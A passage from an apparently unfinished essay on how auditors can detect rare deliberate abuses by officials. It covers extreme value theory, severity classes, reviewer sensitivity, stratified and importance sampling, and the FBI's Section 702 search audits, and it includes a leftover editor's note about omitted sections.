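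The more general method makes no assumption about small and medium cases. The statistician picks a high threshold and looks only at how far the cases above it exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, if the threshold is high enough, the probability that this excess is greater than w is approximately

(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ is 1/α. With estimates of both, the statistician can calculate the probability of a case of any size, including sizes nobody has yet observed.

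Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied this method to 565 conflicts of the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They estimated ξ at about 1.5 to 1.6, which implies an infinite mean. Since no war can kill more people than are alive, they transformed the data before fitting the formula, making a death toll equal to the world's population infinite and leaving smaller tolls almost unchanged. They then converted the result back. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose the same procedure for any quantity with a very high but finite limit. They call the result a shadow mean because the data do not show it directly. For conflicts with at least 145,000 casualties, adjusted to today's population, the shadow mean was 36.9 million and the ordinary average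 was 17.7 million. Across all the thresholds they tried, the shadow mean was 1.85 to 2.88 times the ordinary average.

Their later study covers 72 epidemics. For the 25 that killed more than about 200,000 people, the average was 13.9 million deaths and the shadow mean was 20.1 million. For all 72, the correction raises the average from 4.9 million to 7 million. The estimate of ξ was 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so there are too few data to show how heavy the tail is, or even that ξ exceeds 1. The size of the correction is therefore less reliable than its direction.

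AI researchers have tested extreme value methods on a problem like the auditor's, extrapolating from a small sample to a much larger population. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model that had behaved safely in a small test would do something dangerous after many more queries. They scored each test query by the estimated probability that the model would give a harmful answer, even if it usually refused. They then fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. They used only 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

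The method worked because each harmless answer came with a measure of how close the model was to giving a harmful one. Auditors can sometimes get a similar measure. For example, if a benefits agency wrongly stops payments, a reviewer can record how many weeks each family went without income. The longest cases in the sample are then a reasonable guide to the longest ones outside it. Extreme value theory can give the auditor a better estimate of the worst accidents than the sample average or maximum.

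Deliberate abuse comes from a different process than ordinary errors, so the errors give no information about it. Suppose that harm from ordinary errors in the running example instead follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 unit and an exponent of 2. An auditor who estimated this distribution perfectly would expect 10,000 × (1/10,000)^2 = 0.0001 errors a year with at least 10,000 units of harm, or one in 10,000 years. The authority actually commits ten abuses of that size every year.

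Jones and colleagues limit their claim in the same way. They assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and point out that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

Cirillo and Taleb explicitly avoid assuming that wars come from a single process, yet they fit one curve to all of them. They have enough large wars to do so, with 331 of the 565 conflicts above the threshold they used for unadjusted casualties. In the audit, the theory would still apply above a threshold so high that only abuses exceed it. But 95 percent of samples contain nothing above such a threshold, and nearly all the rest contain a single case, which is not enough to fit a curve. An auditor could build a larger collection from abuses that courts or journalists have exposed at similar authorities, and use it to estimate how bad abuses tend to be. That collection would be little help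 in estimating how many abuses this authority commits.

### Whether harms fit on one scale

The weight of 10,000 is a guess, and the claim that abuses make up most of the harm depends on it. If one abuse does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, the ten abuses account for 9 percent of the total harm. If it does as much as 1,000, they account for half. The weight doesn't affect the chance that the sample misses all ten.

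The Cambridge index answers the charge of arbitrariness by basing its measure of harm on sentencing guidelines. Its designers require such a measure to meet a democratic standard, be reliable and cost its users very little, according to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology's *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)*. The guidelines let them meet all three requirements. They use the guidelines' starting points rather than the sentences courts pass, because those sentences depend heavily on the offender's record. An authority that refuses permits or stops benefits has no comparable table of penalties, so whoever writes one for the audit will be deciding how bad the authority looks.

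A more basic objection is that harms to different people cannot be added up at all, whatever the weights. Suppose that next year the clerks eliminate all 10,000 ordinary errors and the official persecutes eleven people instead of ten. Total harm is still 110,000 units, so the published figure would not change. Few people would accept that better clerical work had made up for the eleventh victim. Defenders of a common scale can reply that an error rate is a scale too, and a worse one, since it lets the authority make up for an abuse by avoiding a single clerical error. That is a good argument against the error rate, but it doesn't justify adding up harms to different people.

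The auditor can avoid the problem by sorting wrong decisions into severity classes and setting a separate tolerance for each. This requires agreement on which harms are worse than others, but not on how many minor ones equal a grave one. Here is an invented scheme, with an intermediate class added to the running example:

| Class | Example | Tolerance per year | What 5,000 reviews can do |
|---|---|---|---|
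| Minor | A letter goes to the wrong address | 15,000 | If 50 turn up, show with 95% confidence that the true number is below about 13,000 |
| Serious | A clerk stops a benefit for a month by mistake | 1,000 | Find at least one with 99% probability if there are 1,000 |
| Grave | An official ruins someone on purpose | None | Find at least one with 4.9% probability if there are ten |

When each row has its own tolerance, a good result in the first row cannot offset a bad one in the third, and one grave case is enough to fail the authority. An overall average, weighted or not, would also hide how much less the audit can do about grave abuses than about minor errors.

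Severity classes still require some judgements about relative harm. Someone must draw the boundaries, and an authority that controls them can move embarrassing cases down a class. The auditor should therefore fix the definitions before drawing the sample, and should base them on what happened to the person as well as on intent. A clerical error that leaves a family homeless belongs in the gravest class even though nobody intended it. The auditor must also decide how to divide the budget, since spending more on finding grave cases leaves less for measuring minor ones. That decision requires comparing the value of different kinds of information, but not deciding how many misaddressed letters are as bad as one ruined life.

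## Abuses missing from the records and abuses reviewers pass

An auditor finds an abuse only if the decision is on the list, the draw selects it and the reviewer recognises it. The 4.9 percent chance in the running example accounts only for the draw, because the example assumes a complete list and a perfect reviewer. Let q be the chance that an abuse appears in the sampling frame, f the sampling fraction and v the reviewer sensitivity. Each abuse then comes to light with probability q × f × v, and the chance of finding at least one of K abuses is approximately

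1 − (1 − qfv)^K

If the list is complete but reviewers recognise only half of the abuses they read, each abuse has a 0.25 percent chance of being found instead of 0.5 percent. The chance of finding at least one of the ten falls from 4.9 to 2.5 percent.

| Chance an abuse is on the list | Reviewer sensitivity | 5,000 reviews, ten abuses | Every listed decision, ten abuses | Every listed decision, one abuse |
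|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 50% | 2.5% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 2.0% | 99.4% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.2% | 94.4% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.2% | 40.1% | 5% |

A larger budget raises only f, which cannot exceed 1. With a complete list and 50 percent sensitivity, the auditor needs about 518,000 reviews for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten abuses, twice as many as with perfect reviewers. If half the abuses are also missing from the list, no budget can reach 95 percent, because reviewing every listed decision gives a 94.4 percent chance. If there is only one abuse and the list is complete, reviewing every decision with 50 percent sensitivity gives a 50 percent chance of finding it.

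### One disguise for all ten

The formula overstates the audit's chance of detecting abuse because it treats each miss as independent, and an official who has found a good pretext will probably use it again. Suppose he refuses all ten permits on safety grounds and backs each refusal with an invented inspection note. Reviewers will pass all ten files if they take the notes at face value, but will catch every one they open if they check the notes against the inspectors' diaries.

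Say there is a 50 percent chance that the disguise fools every reviewer and a 50 percent chance that it fools none. Sensitivity is still 50 percent on average, but the results differ:

| Reviews | Chance of a find if misses are independent | Chance of a find if one disguise fools all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 259,000 | 75% | 47.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

Using the same disguise on all ten files hardly affects the chance of detection in a small sample, because the auditor almost never draws more than one of them. It matters a great deal in a large sample. The 99.9 percent in the bottom row assumes that the official has to escape detection separately on each file, but with a shared disguise he only has to fool the reviewer once. Past a certain point, having the same kind of reviewer read more files doesn't improve the chance of detection.

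Similarly, an official who knows one way to act without leaving a record can use it for every victim, which would leave all ten abuses off the list.

### Reviewing every recorded search

Reviewers moved from samples to a full review when checking the FBI's searches for Americans in a foreign intelligence database. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The collection also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and FBI staff can search for these Americans by name, phone number or email address. Each search must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, and the person running it needs specific facts to support that expectation.

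For years FBI staff broke this rule on a scale that sampled audits are good at catching. Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* reports that a court opinion of April 2022, released in May 2023, disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches of surveillance data. According to DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), improper searches in 2020 and 2021 covered people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress. Many improper searches came from batch jobs, in which one mistaken decision sets off thousands of searches.

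By 2023 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, saw encouraging signs. It added that Justice Department reviewers could examine only a fraction of the searches, so serious violations might still have gone undetected.

Congress removed that limit in April 2024 with a law requiring the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every search that the FBI identified as concerning an American. The law also required a lawyer or supervisor to approve such searches beforehand. Searches on politicians and journalists needed approval from the FBI's deputy director, which made them a separate stratum. The audit requirement was due to expire by 20 April 2026. The inspector general recommended that the department keep reviewing every search even if the requirement expired, and the FBI replied that it would continue working with the department to do so.

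A full review was feasible because the number of searches had fallen so sharply. The FBI reported about 2.96 million searches for Americans in the year to November 2021 and 5,518 in the year to November 2024. Part of the fall came from a software change in 2021 that required staff to opt in to searching this collection. Some FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline were also deterring staff from searches they should run, which could lead them to miss a threat. Nobody has analysed the causes, and none of the searchers the inspector general interviewed said they were reluctant themselves.

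### What the full review found

In the first year under the new law, the Justice Department's National Security Division reviewed about 9,089 searches and judged 127 of them noncompliant, for a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. The inspector general relied on these judgments and did not re-examine individual searches.

Sixty-eight of the 127 searches failed the legal standard. In 37 of these, someone had mistyped a search term, so the FBI had no facts to justify searching for the mistyped term. In another 13, the searcher had left out a limit, such as a restriction to one type of case. The remaining 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis, mostly because nothing adequately tied the search term to the subject of an investigation, or the subject to a foreign power. The other 59 searches met the legal standard but broke a procedural rule, usually the one requiring a lawyer's approval.

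In these figures, the 18 searches without enough facts come closest to the abuses an auditor would most want to find, although the inspector general does not describe them as deliberate. A random sample of 498 searches, the size the division used elsewhere in its reviews, would have had a 64 percent chance of including at least one of the 18. Had there been only one such search, the chance would have been 5.5 percent. The full review was a real improvement over sampling because a reviewer checked every search that was in the log and correctly labeled.

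### Searches with the wrong label

The person who runs a search also labels whether it concerns an American. The full review covers only searches labeled as concerning an American, so it leaves out searches about Americans that were labeled otherwise.

The division checks the other searches by sampling. In a random sample of 498 from across the FBI, it found two searches for Americans labelled as searches for foreigners. It found 64 more among 10,667 searches at 18 field offices and one headquarters division. The 66 mislabelled searches were 0.6 percent of those it examined. One employee who relied on outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of them, and without that person the rate would have been less than half as high. Because the rate depends so heavily on one employee, it is a poor guide to error rates at the offices the division did not visit.

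Most of these mistakes look innocent, but mislabelling a search is also an obvious way to escape review. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes an employee who labelled a search for an American as a search for a foreigner to see the results without writing a justification. The search met the legal standard, and the FBI treated the incident as negligence. Another employee ran searches on members of media organisations, and the FBI referred that person for investigation into whether they had intentionally avoided seeking approval by marking the searches as not sensitive.

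In the running example, an official with this power could choose which of his decisions went on the auditor's list. If he kept all ten abuses off it, q and the detection probability would both be zero, no matter how many listed decisions the auditor read.

### Searches outside the log

A second gap came from a filter in the FBI's main search system. It let staff pick a participant in a foreign target's communications from a list and read only that participant's messages. If the participant was an American, this amounted to a search for an American, but the system did not record it as one or require a lawyer's approval or a written reason.

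No review of the logs could have revealed this. The division's lawyers have no access to the system, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it during visits and training. Over the years they have identified several functions that led to violations. They learned of the filter in August 2024, told the court, and concluded after some months that using it counted as a search. The FBI turned it off in early 2025, rebuilt it to record each use, and later turned it back on with the division's agreement.

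The division could not check the earlier searches because no record of them existed. It reasoned that most, "but not necessarily all", would probably have met the legal standard, since each one narrowed a search that somebody had already run. That argument is fair for typical use but offers little reassurance about targeted abuse, because an agent who wanted to read a particular American's messages could start from a legitimate search for a foreigner and then narrow it.

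Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article by critics of the programme, argues that the true number of searches for Americans in 2024 and 2025 is therefore unknown, and so is the compliance rate. A hypothetical calculation supports this argument. If staff had used the filter to search for Americans 1,000 times in the year of the full review, every one of those searches would probably have broken the rules on approval and record-keeping, and the compliance rate would have been about 89 percent instead of 98.6 percent. No one can determine the actual number of such searches.

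The FBI's own audit office also set out to review every search for an American from April 2024, but it did not obtain the logs of the FBI's second search system until March 2025. The division was receiving logs from both systems.

### The secret ruling and the official figures

*Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet dated 19 March, gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent and states that the Justice Department and the FBI's audit office review all searches for Americans. According to the small print, the compliance rate applies to "FBI-identified" searches. FBI Director Kash Patel has told Congress that searches are "over 99 percent compliant", as Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports.

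Supporters outside the government also point to improvements. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) draws on a report by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, who put FBI compliance at 98.5 percent and inferred that the reforms were deterring unnecessary searches. The post also notes that the FBI now records and restricts use of the filter. In 2019–2021 reviewers found tens of thousands of improper searches in batch jobs, and since September 2023 they have found two that failed the legal standard. The evidence for better conduct in recorded searches is strong, but none of it covers searches that left no record.

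The surveillance court signed a ruling on this problem two days before the date on the fact sheet. The ruling is still secret, so what is known comes from press reports and senators. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which summarises reporting by Wired and the New York Times, the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the required approvals, reasons and records. It held that narrowing results to one American's messages amounts to a search for that person, and ordered the government to rebuild the filters, but it authorised another year of collection. The Justice Department is reportedly appealing. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the court was objecting to the FBI filter the division approved in 2025, to similar tools at other agencies, or to both.

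The government had until 13 September 2026 to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions, but missed the deadline. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded its release in October. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for it on 24 November, and the ruling was still secret four days later, according to Rijo (2026) in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*.

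Section 702 lapsed on 12 June after the House rejected a short extension, but collection continues under the court's order until March 2027. Congress is now arguing over renewal. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* describes a bill that the House passed in April and the Senate declined to take up in June. It would require the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review every FBI search for an American each month, and would make knowing violations a crime. Having another office read the same log would raise the chance of catching an improper search recorded there, but would not help detect searches missing from the log.

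### What a reviewer can recognise

Of the 68 searches that failed the legal standard, 50 involved a mistyped term or a missing limit. A reviewer can often spot such a mistake by comparing the search with the form on which a lawyer approved it. These slips may be the main remaining problem, or reviewers may catch nearly all of them and hardly ever detect an invented reason for a search. Either could produce the same figures, because the mix of violations found depends both on how often each kind occurs and on how likely reviewers are to detect it.

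An agent who wants to know whom his former wife is writing to could falsely claim that an informant has linked her email address to a foreign suspect. The search term in the log matches the one on the form, a lawyer has approved it, and the written reason meets the standard. A reviewer who sees only the log and the form would find nothing to object to. To catch him, the reviewer would need to see the informant's file or know that he was once married to her.

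Besides reading the log, the Justice Department's reviewers obtain supporting documents through the FBI's audit office and can question the agent or the office's lawyer. But much of what they see comes from the organisation under review, and sometimes from the person who ran the search.

Reviewers can also misread the rule in the same way. In 2021 the court found that the FBI and the Justice Department still lacked a common understanding of the legal standard, and called the FBI's reading "unreasonably lenient". Adding more auditors who applied that reading would not have caught the improper searches it allowed.

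Changes in the reviewers also make trends hard to interpret. The FBI's audit office examined 2,159 searches from the year to March 2021 and found that 82 percent met the standard. Its next audit examined 558 searches from July 2021 to March 2022 and found that 96 percent did. Both samples included searches of surveillance data other than Section 702 data. The FBI had introduced major reforms in between, so conduct very likely improved. But Justice Department staff said that the audit office had also become better at applying the standard. The real improvement was smaller than 14 points if the office's earlier mistakes were mostly false alarms, and larger if they were mostly missed violations.

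### Comparing independent records

An organisation can find cases missing from its list by comparing the list with a record that someone else keeps for another purpose. For example, a permit office could match its list of decisions against the post room's record of outgoing letters, or a benefits agency could match its list against the bank's record of payments.

Suppose the official in the running example keeps two of his ten abuses off the list. The auditor compares the list with the post room's record and finds 300 decisions missing from the list: the two abuses and 298 clerical slips. Reading all 300 takes 6 percent of the budget and finds both abuses if reviewers are perfect. If reviewers have only a 50 percent chance of recognising each abuse, independently, they still have a 75 percent chance of recognising at least one. Leaving the two abuses off the list has therefore made them far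 easier to find. The other 4,700 reviews, spent on the list, have only a 3.7 percent chance of finding any of the remaining eight, even with perfect reviewers.

Comparing two records works only if they capture different evidence of the same event. Two copies of the FBI's search log would both have lacked the filter searches, because the software did not treat them as searches. A record of which messages the system displayed to whom could have shown messages on an agent's screen without a matching search. The official must also be unable to control what the second record contains. If he can tell the post room to leave a letter out of its book, the two records will match and the auditor will miss the omission.

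Records of refused requests are useful too, because they show what someone tried to do. The FBI keeps no record of searches on politicians and journalists that its deputy director declined to approve. The inspector general recommended keeping one and suggested that a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI objected that this would take extra resources without adding any privacy protection.

### A second reader with other information

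A second review can catch abuses the first reviewer missed, but while unread files remain, an auditor on a fixed budget will often do better to review those instead. If two independent reviewers with 50 percent sensitivity read the same 2,500 files, they recognise 75 percent of the abuses in them, and the chance of finding at least one of the ten is 1.9 percent. If they split 5,000 files between them, the chance is 2.5 percent. A second reviewer of the same file can add at most as many finds as a first reviewer of a new one, and usually adds fewer, because the first reviewer has already caught some of the abuses.

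When reviewers already read every record, as they do with recorded searches for Americans, adding a second reader is one of the few remaining ways to improve detection. If each reader independently has a 50 percent chance of recognizing a given abuse, the second raises the chance that at least one of them recognizes it from 50 to 75 percent. There is no improvement if the second reader has the same papers and the same blind spots as the first.

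The two reviews in the FBI's arrangement are less separate than Patel's description of a "continuous double audit" suggests. Justice Department staff told the inspector general that their review was independent, but they consult the audit office's worksheet before they contact an agent, and the inspector general notes that each office's assessments can affect the other's findings. Sharing the worksheet is meant to spare agents from answering the same questions twice. An auditor could keep most of that benefit by having each reviewer record a provisional judgement before seeing the other's.

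The inspector general thought the two reviews largely duplicated each other and recommended that the audit office review areas the Justice Department does not cover. To catch the agent who looked up his former wife, the second reader would need different evidence, such as the informant's file or a record of what the agent did with the results. Such a review is slower and gives the reader sensitive information about informants and staff, so it may be practical only for a small share of cases.

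An auditor can also use two readers to estimate roughly how many improper decisions both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 improper decisions, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second reader caught 12 of the first reader's 20, or 60 percent. If the readers are independent, the second reader's 15 finds should be about 60 percent of the total, which is therefore about 25. Together they found 23, so about two remain. But if another 25 improper decisions are disguised well enough to fool both readers, the lists and the estimate of 25 would not change, though the true number would be 50.

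This is an editor's note, to be removed before publication. This section omits the rare-target search studies (Wolfe and colleagues, with replications), the two tax-audit studies (Alstadsæter and colleagues; Guyton and colleagues) and the 2022 searches for a senator and a state judge. The supplied pages do not cover them, and the researcher asked for another pass before the missing half is written. The studies belong under "What a reviewer can recognise", and the searches under "Reviewing every recorded search". The remedies are based on the Section 702 material and worked arithmetic, without outside sources.

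## Sampling more where abuse is likelier or worse

If an auditor samples decisions purely at random, an order closing someone's business has the same 0.5 percent chance of review as a change of address. An auditor who has some idea where abuse is likely can make the same 5,000 reviews much more useful by dividing the decisions into strata, which are groups defined before sampling, and reviewing a larger share of the decisions in riskier strata.

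Suppose that 20,000 of the million decisions in the running example affect people whom officials have an unusual motive to harm, and that eight of the ten abuses are among them. The auditor reviews 4,000 decisions from this stratum and 1,000 from the other 980,000. Each of the eight abuses then has a 20 percent chance of selection, and each of the other two has about a 0.1 percent chance. The auditor misses all ten with probability 0.8^8 × 0.999^2, or about 0.17, so the detection probability is 83 percent, compared with 4.9 percent when all decisions are sampled at the same rate. Drawing all 5,000 reviews from the stratum raises the detection probability to 90 percent.

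These gains depend on the abuses being where the auditor expects them:

| Abuses in the stratum | Abuses elsewhere | Plain random sample | 4,000 reviews in the stratum, 1,000 elsewhere | All 5,000 in the stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4.9% | 83% | 90% |
| 1 | 9 | 4.9% | 21% | 25% |
| 0 | 10 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0% |

The mixed design in the fourth column does worse than plain random sampling if the stratum holds no abuse. But if the stratum is unrelated to abuse, the two designs do equally well on average. An abuse then has a 2 percent chance of falling in the stratum, so its overall chance of selection is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.5 percent, the same as in a plain random sample. The mixed design does worse only if abuse is rarer inside the stratum than outside, for example because officials know which files auditors read most and choose their victims elsewhere.

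### Choosing the strata

The auditor has to assign every decision to a stratum before reading any of them, so the strata must be based on facts already in the records. *Sample Design for Audit Populations* (Norris, 2018) describes this constraint in audits of Medi-Cal, California's health programme for people on low incomes. Auditors know the amount of every claim in advance but learn how much of it was improper only if they examine it, so audit strata are often based on the claim amount. An authority that decides about people has no single figure like this, but its records show whom a decision affected, which power the official used and how severe the consequences were.

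Grouping cases into strata by the person affected is well suited to detecting political abuse. Journalists, election candidates and judges can all cause trouble for an authority, and the auditor can identify many of them from press accreditation lists, election filings and court rosters. These lists miss freelance reporters without accreditation and critics who have not yet announced their candidacy. They also create risks for the people on them, because auditors using the mixed design open those people's files 196 times as often as anyone else's, and an official looking for someone to harass could use a leaked list.

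Personal grudges are harder to list. An auditor could match the names and addresses in the decisions against officials' relatives, former spouses, neighbours, business partners and opponents in lawsuits. This would catch an official who rules on his former wife's permit, but not one who rules on an applicant who humiliated him at school. The authority would also have to hold a lot of private information about its staff.

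The power an official used is usually easier to establish, because records include the type of decision. An auditor might group discretionary refusals, emergency orders and decisions that overrode a colleague's recommendation into one stratum. An official can avoid that stratum only by using a different power, which may do less damage.

The auditor can review every one of the most severe decisions. Suppose 500 decisions a year close a business or take away a home. Reviewing all 500 would use a tenth of the budget, and perfect reviewers would find every abuse among them, even if there were only one. This works only for a small stratum, because reviewing the whole stratum of 20,000 would take four times the budget.

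Severity can also justify extra reviews where abuse is less likely. Imagine a second stratum of 5,000 decisions containing one abuse, which would do ten times as much harm as any other abuse. A review there has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding an abuse, compared with 1 in 2,500 in the first stratum of 20,000, but the expected harm uncovered per review is five times as high. An auditor would start with the second stratum to find the worst abuse, or with the first to find any abuse at all.

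### Why detection concentrates reviews and estimation spreads them

After choosing the strata, the auditor has to divide the budget between them. If the only aim is to find at least one abuse, and the auditor knows how many each stratum holds, the next review should always go where there are the most abuses per unread decision. At the start, that ratio is 8 in 20,000 inside the stratum and 2 in 980,000 outside it. If the auditor reads 4,000 decisions inside the stratum without finding an abuse, the ratio inside rises to 8 in 16,000. The auditor therefore has no reason to look outside the stratum until they have read every decision inside it.

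Estimation, by contrast, requires spreading reviews across strata. Each stratum adds some uncertainty to the estimate, and the first few reviews there reduce it much more than later ones do. After a certain point, the next review would reduce uncertainty more in another stratum. Even a stratum with few problems needs some reviews, because the estimate has to cover it too.

The standard solution is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It minimises the error of the estimate by making the number of reviews in each stratum proportional to

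N_h × S_h

where N_h is the number of decisions in stratum h and S_h is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary in whatever the auditor is estimating. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics program, gives a version for strata with different costs, which divides this product by the square root of the cost of one review.

The allocation depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. If the auditor is estimating the rate of ordinary errors, and that rate is 1 percent both inside and outside the stratum, the standard deviations are equal. Neyman allocation then gives each stratum its proportional share, 100 reviews inside and 4,900 outside, which is practically the same as a plain random sample.

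If the auditor wants to estimate the number of abuses, the stratum should get more reviews. For rare events, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the rate. Abuse is 196 times as common inside the stratum as outside, so the standard deviation is 14 times as high. Neyman allocation therefore assigns 1,111 reviews to the stratum and 3,889 to the rest.

| Design | Reviews in the stratum | Reviews elsewhere | Detection probability | Standard error of the estimated number of abuses |
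|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman allocation for the error rate | 100 | 4,900 | 4.9% | 45 |
| Neyman allocation for the number of abuses | 1,111 | 3,889 | 37% | 25 |
| Mixed design | 4,000 | 1,000 | 83% | 45 |
| Everything in the stratum | 5,000 | 0 | 90% | No estimate possible |

The mixed design is 17 times as likely as a plain random sample to find an abuse, but it estimates the number of abuses no more precisely. Neyman allocation estimates it more precisely, but a standard error of 25 is still too large to be useful when the true number is ten. An auditor with this budget therefore loses little by ignoring the number of abuses and concentrating on detection. The main drawback of the mixed design is that it estimates the error rate less precisely. The standard error of that rate rises from 0.14 to 0.31 percentage points because 1,000 reviews now have to represent 98 percent of all decisions.

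Review time also affects the two aims differently. If a review inside the stratum takes four times as long as one outside, Neyman allocation halves the stratum's sampling fraction relative to the rest. For detection, the auditor divides the abuse rate by the full review time instead of its square root. But abuse is so much more common in the stratum that reviews there would have to take nearly 200 times as long before it made sense to start elsewhere.

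Using 1,000 reviews outside the stratum lowers the detection probability from 90 to 83 percent and is rarely a good hedge. If the auditor thinks the stratum holds either eight of the ten abuses or none, the mixed design has a better average chance of finding at least one only when the auditor puts the probability of eight below about 13 percent.

The better reason for these reviews is that they give every decision a minimum chance of selection, called a random floor. Without this floor, the auditor could draw no conclusions about 980,000 decisions, and officials could be certain that nobody would check them. GAO's *Using Probability, Nonprobability, and Certainty Samples* (2017) tells the agency's staff that they can never generalise from a nonprobability sample. An auditor who excludes most decisions from the draw can likewise generalise only to the decisions left in it.

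### Weighting the results

Once sampling fractions differ, the auditor can't estimate the overall error rate by dividing the errors found by the number of reviews. Suppose the decisions in the stratum are complicated, so 5 percent of them contain ordinary errors. The stratum then contains 1,000 of the 10,000 errors. The auditor will find about 200 errors in the 4,000 reviews inside the stratum and about nine in the 1,000 outside. Dividing 209 by 5,000 gives an error rate of 4.2 percent, about four times the true rate.

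To correct this, the auditor multiplies each finding by the inverse of its chance of selection. Statisticians call the result the Horvitz–Thompson estimate:

estimated total = sum over the sample of (value ÷ probability of selection)

A decision in the stratum had a 1 in 5 chance of selection, so it has a weight of 5. A decision elsewhere had a 1 in 980 chance, so it has a weight of 980. The 200 errors from the stratum count as 1,000 and the nine or so from elsewhere count as about 9,000, which brings the estimated rate back to 1 percent.

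The same weights give an unbiased but erratic estimate of the number of abuses. In an average year, the auditor finds 1.6 abuses in the stratum, which count as eight. The auditor finds an abuse outside the stratum only about once in 490 years, so in nearly every year the estimate includes only abuses from the stratum. When the auditor does find one outside it, that abuse counts as 980.

As with average harm, the margin of error calculated from the sample doesn't show this. If the auditor finds two abuses in the stratum and none elsewhere, the calculated standard error is about 6 instead of 45. It makes more sense to weight ordinary errors and to report abuses as a plain count of those found, with the detection probability beside it.

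### Drawing by size or by score

Financial auditors often vary the chance of selection from item to item instead of using a few strata. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor samples individual dollars and reviews the payment each one belongs to, so a $5,000 payment is ten times as likely to be selected as a $500 one. *Statistical Audit Sampling with R* (Derks, 2023) explains the method step by step.

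Auditors commonly select dollars at a fixed interval. If the payments total $10 million and the auditor wants 1,000 selections, the interval is $10,000. Every payment larger than that is certain to contain a selected dollar, so the auditor reviews all the largest payments without having to define a separate stratum for them. If the auditor instead draws one dollar at random from each interval, only payments larger than twice the interval are certain to be selected. Derks notes that a regular pattern in the records may coincide with a fixed interval and make the sample unrepresentative.

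An auditor of decisions about people could assign points for severity instead of dollars. Suppose each of the 20,000 decisions in the stratum gets 50 points and every other decision gets one. The total is 1,980,000 points, so with 5,000 reviews the sampling interval is 396 points. A decision in the stratum then has a 12.6 percent chance of selection, and any other decision has a 0.25 percent chance. The detection probability is 66 percent.

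The points are as arbitrary as the harm weights an auditor might use to calculate average harm, but a bad choice of points matters less. It makes the sample less efficient but doesn't bias the results, because the auditor knows each decision's chance of selection and can correct for it.

YouTube used a related technique, importance sampling, to estimate what share of its videos broke its rules. Liu (2019) explained in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* that reviewers needed to see roughly 100 offending videos to keep the relative error of an estimate within 20 percent, and that a uniform sample often contained no examples of the rarer kinds of violation. YouTube already had software that scored how likely each video was to break the rules. The company used these scores to decide how often to sample a video, then weighted each result by the inverse of that video's sampling rate.

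To get an unbiased estimate with the smallest variance, auditors should select videos with probability proportional to the square root of the estimated violation rate. Videos that are 100 times as likely to break the rules are then sampled ten times as often. Neyman allocation uses the same square root to sample the stratum in the running example 14 times as heavily as the rest. YouTube combined this rule with strata based on the scores, which more than tripled the number of violations in its samples and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30 percent.

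Liu also warned that if past samples contain no violations in some range of scores, the estimated rate there is zero, and an auditor who follows the formula will never sample that range again. The remedy is a "defensive" mixture, in which a fixed share of the sample, between 10 and 50 percent, is drawn at random regardless of score. This also limits the weights. If the share is 20 percent, no weight can exceed five times its value in a plain random sample. The mixed design in the running example is almost exactly such a mixture, and its largest weight, 980, is just under five times the plain weight of 200.

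The method does not prevent misleading margins of error and can make them worse. Liu simulated samples of 1,000 items from a population with a large low-risk group. When a sample included no violation from that group, the calculated standard error was on average 40 percent too small. Importance sampling makes such samples more likely because it takes fewer items from low-risk groups.

### Risk-based surveillance for animal disease

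Veterinary authorities have the most developed methods for calculating how much targeting improves detection. They need to show that a country is free of a disease, or at least that they would very probably have noticed it if it were present. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced scenario-tree modelling, which divides the animals into risk groups and calculates the chance of detection in each. It is still the reference method for complex surveillance systems, according to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*.

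Di Piazza, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, give the calculation in full. It starts with the relative risk of each group, R_i, which is how many times as likely an animal in that group is to be infected as one in a baseline group. If P_i is the group's share of the population, its weighted risk is

W_i = R_i / (P_1R_1 + P_2R_2 + …)

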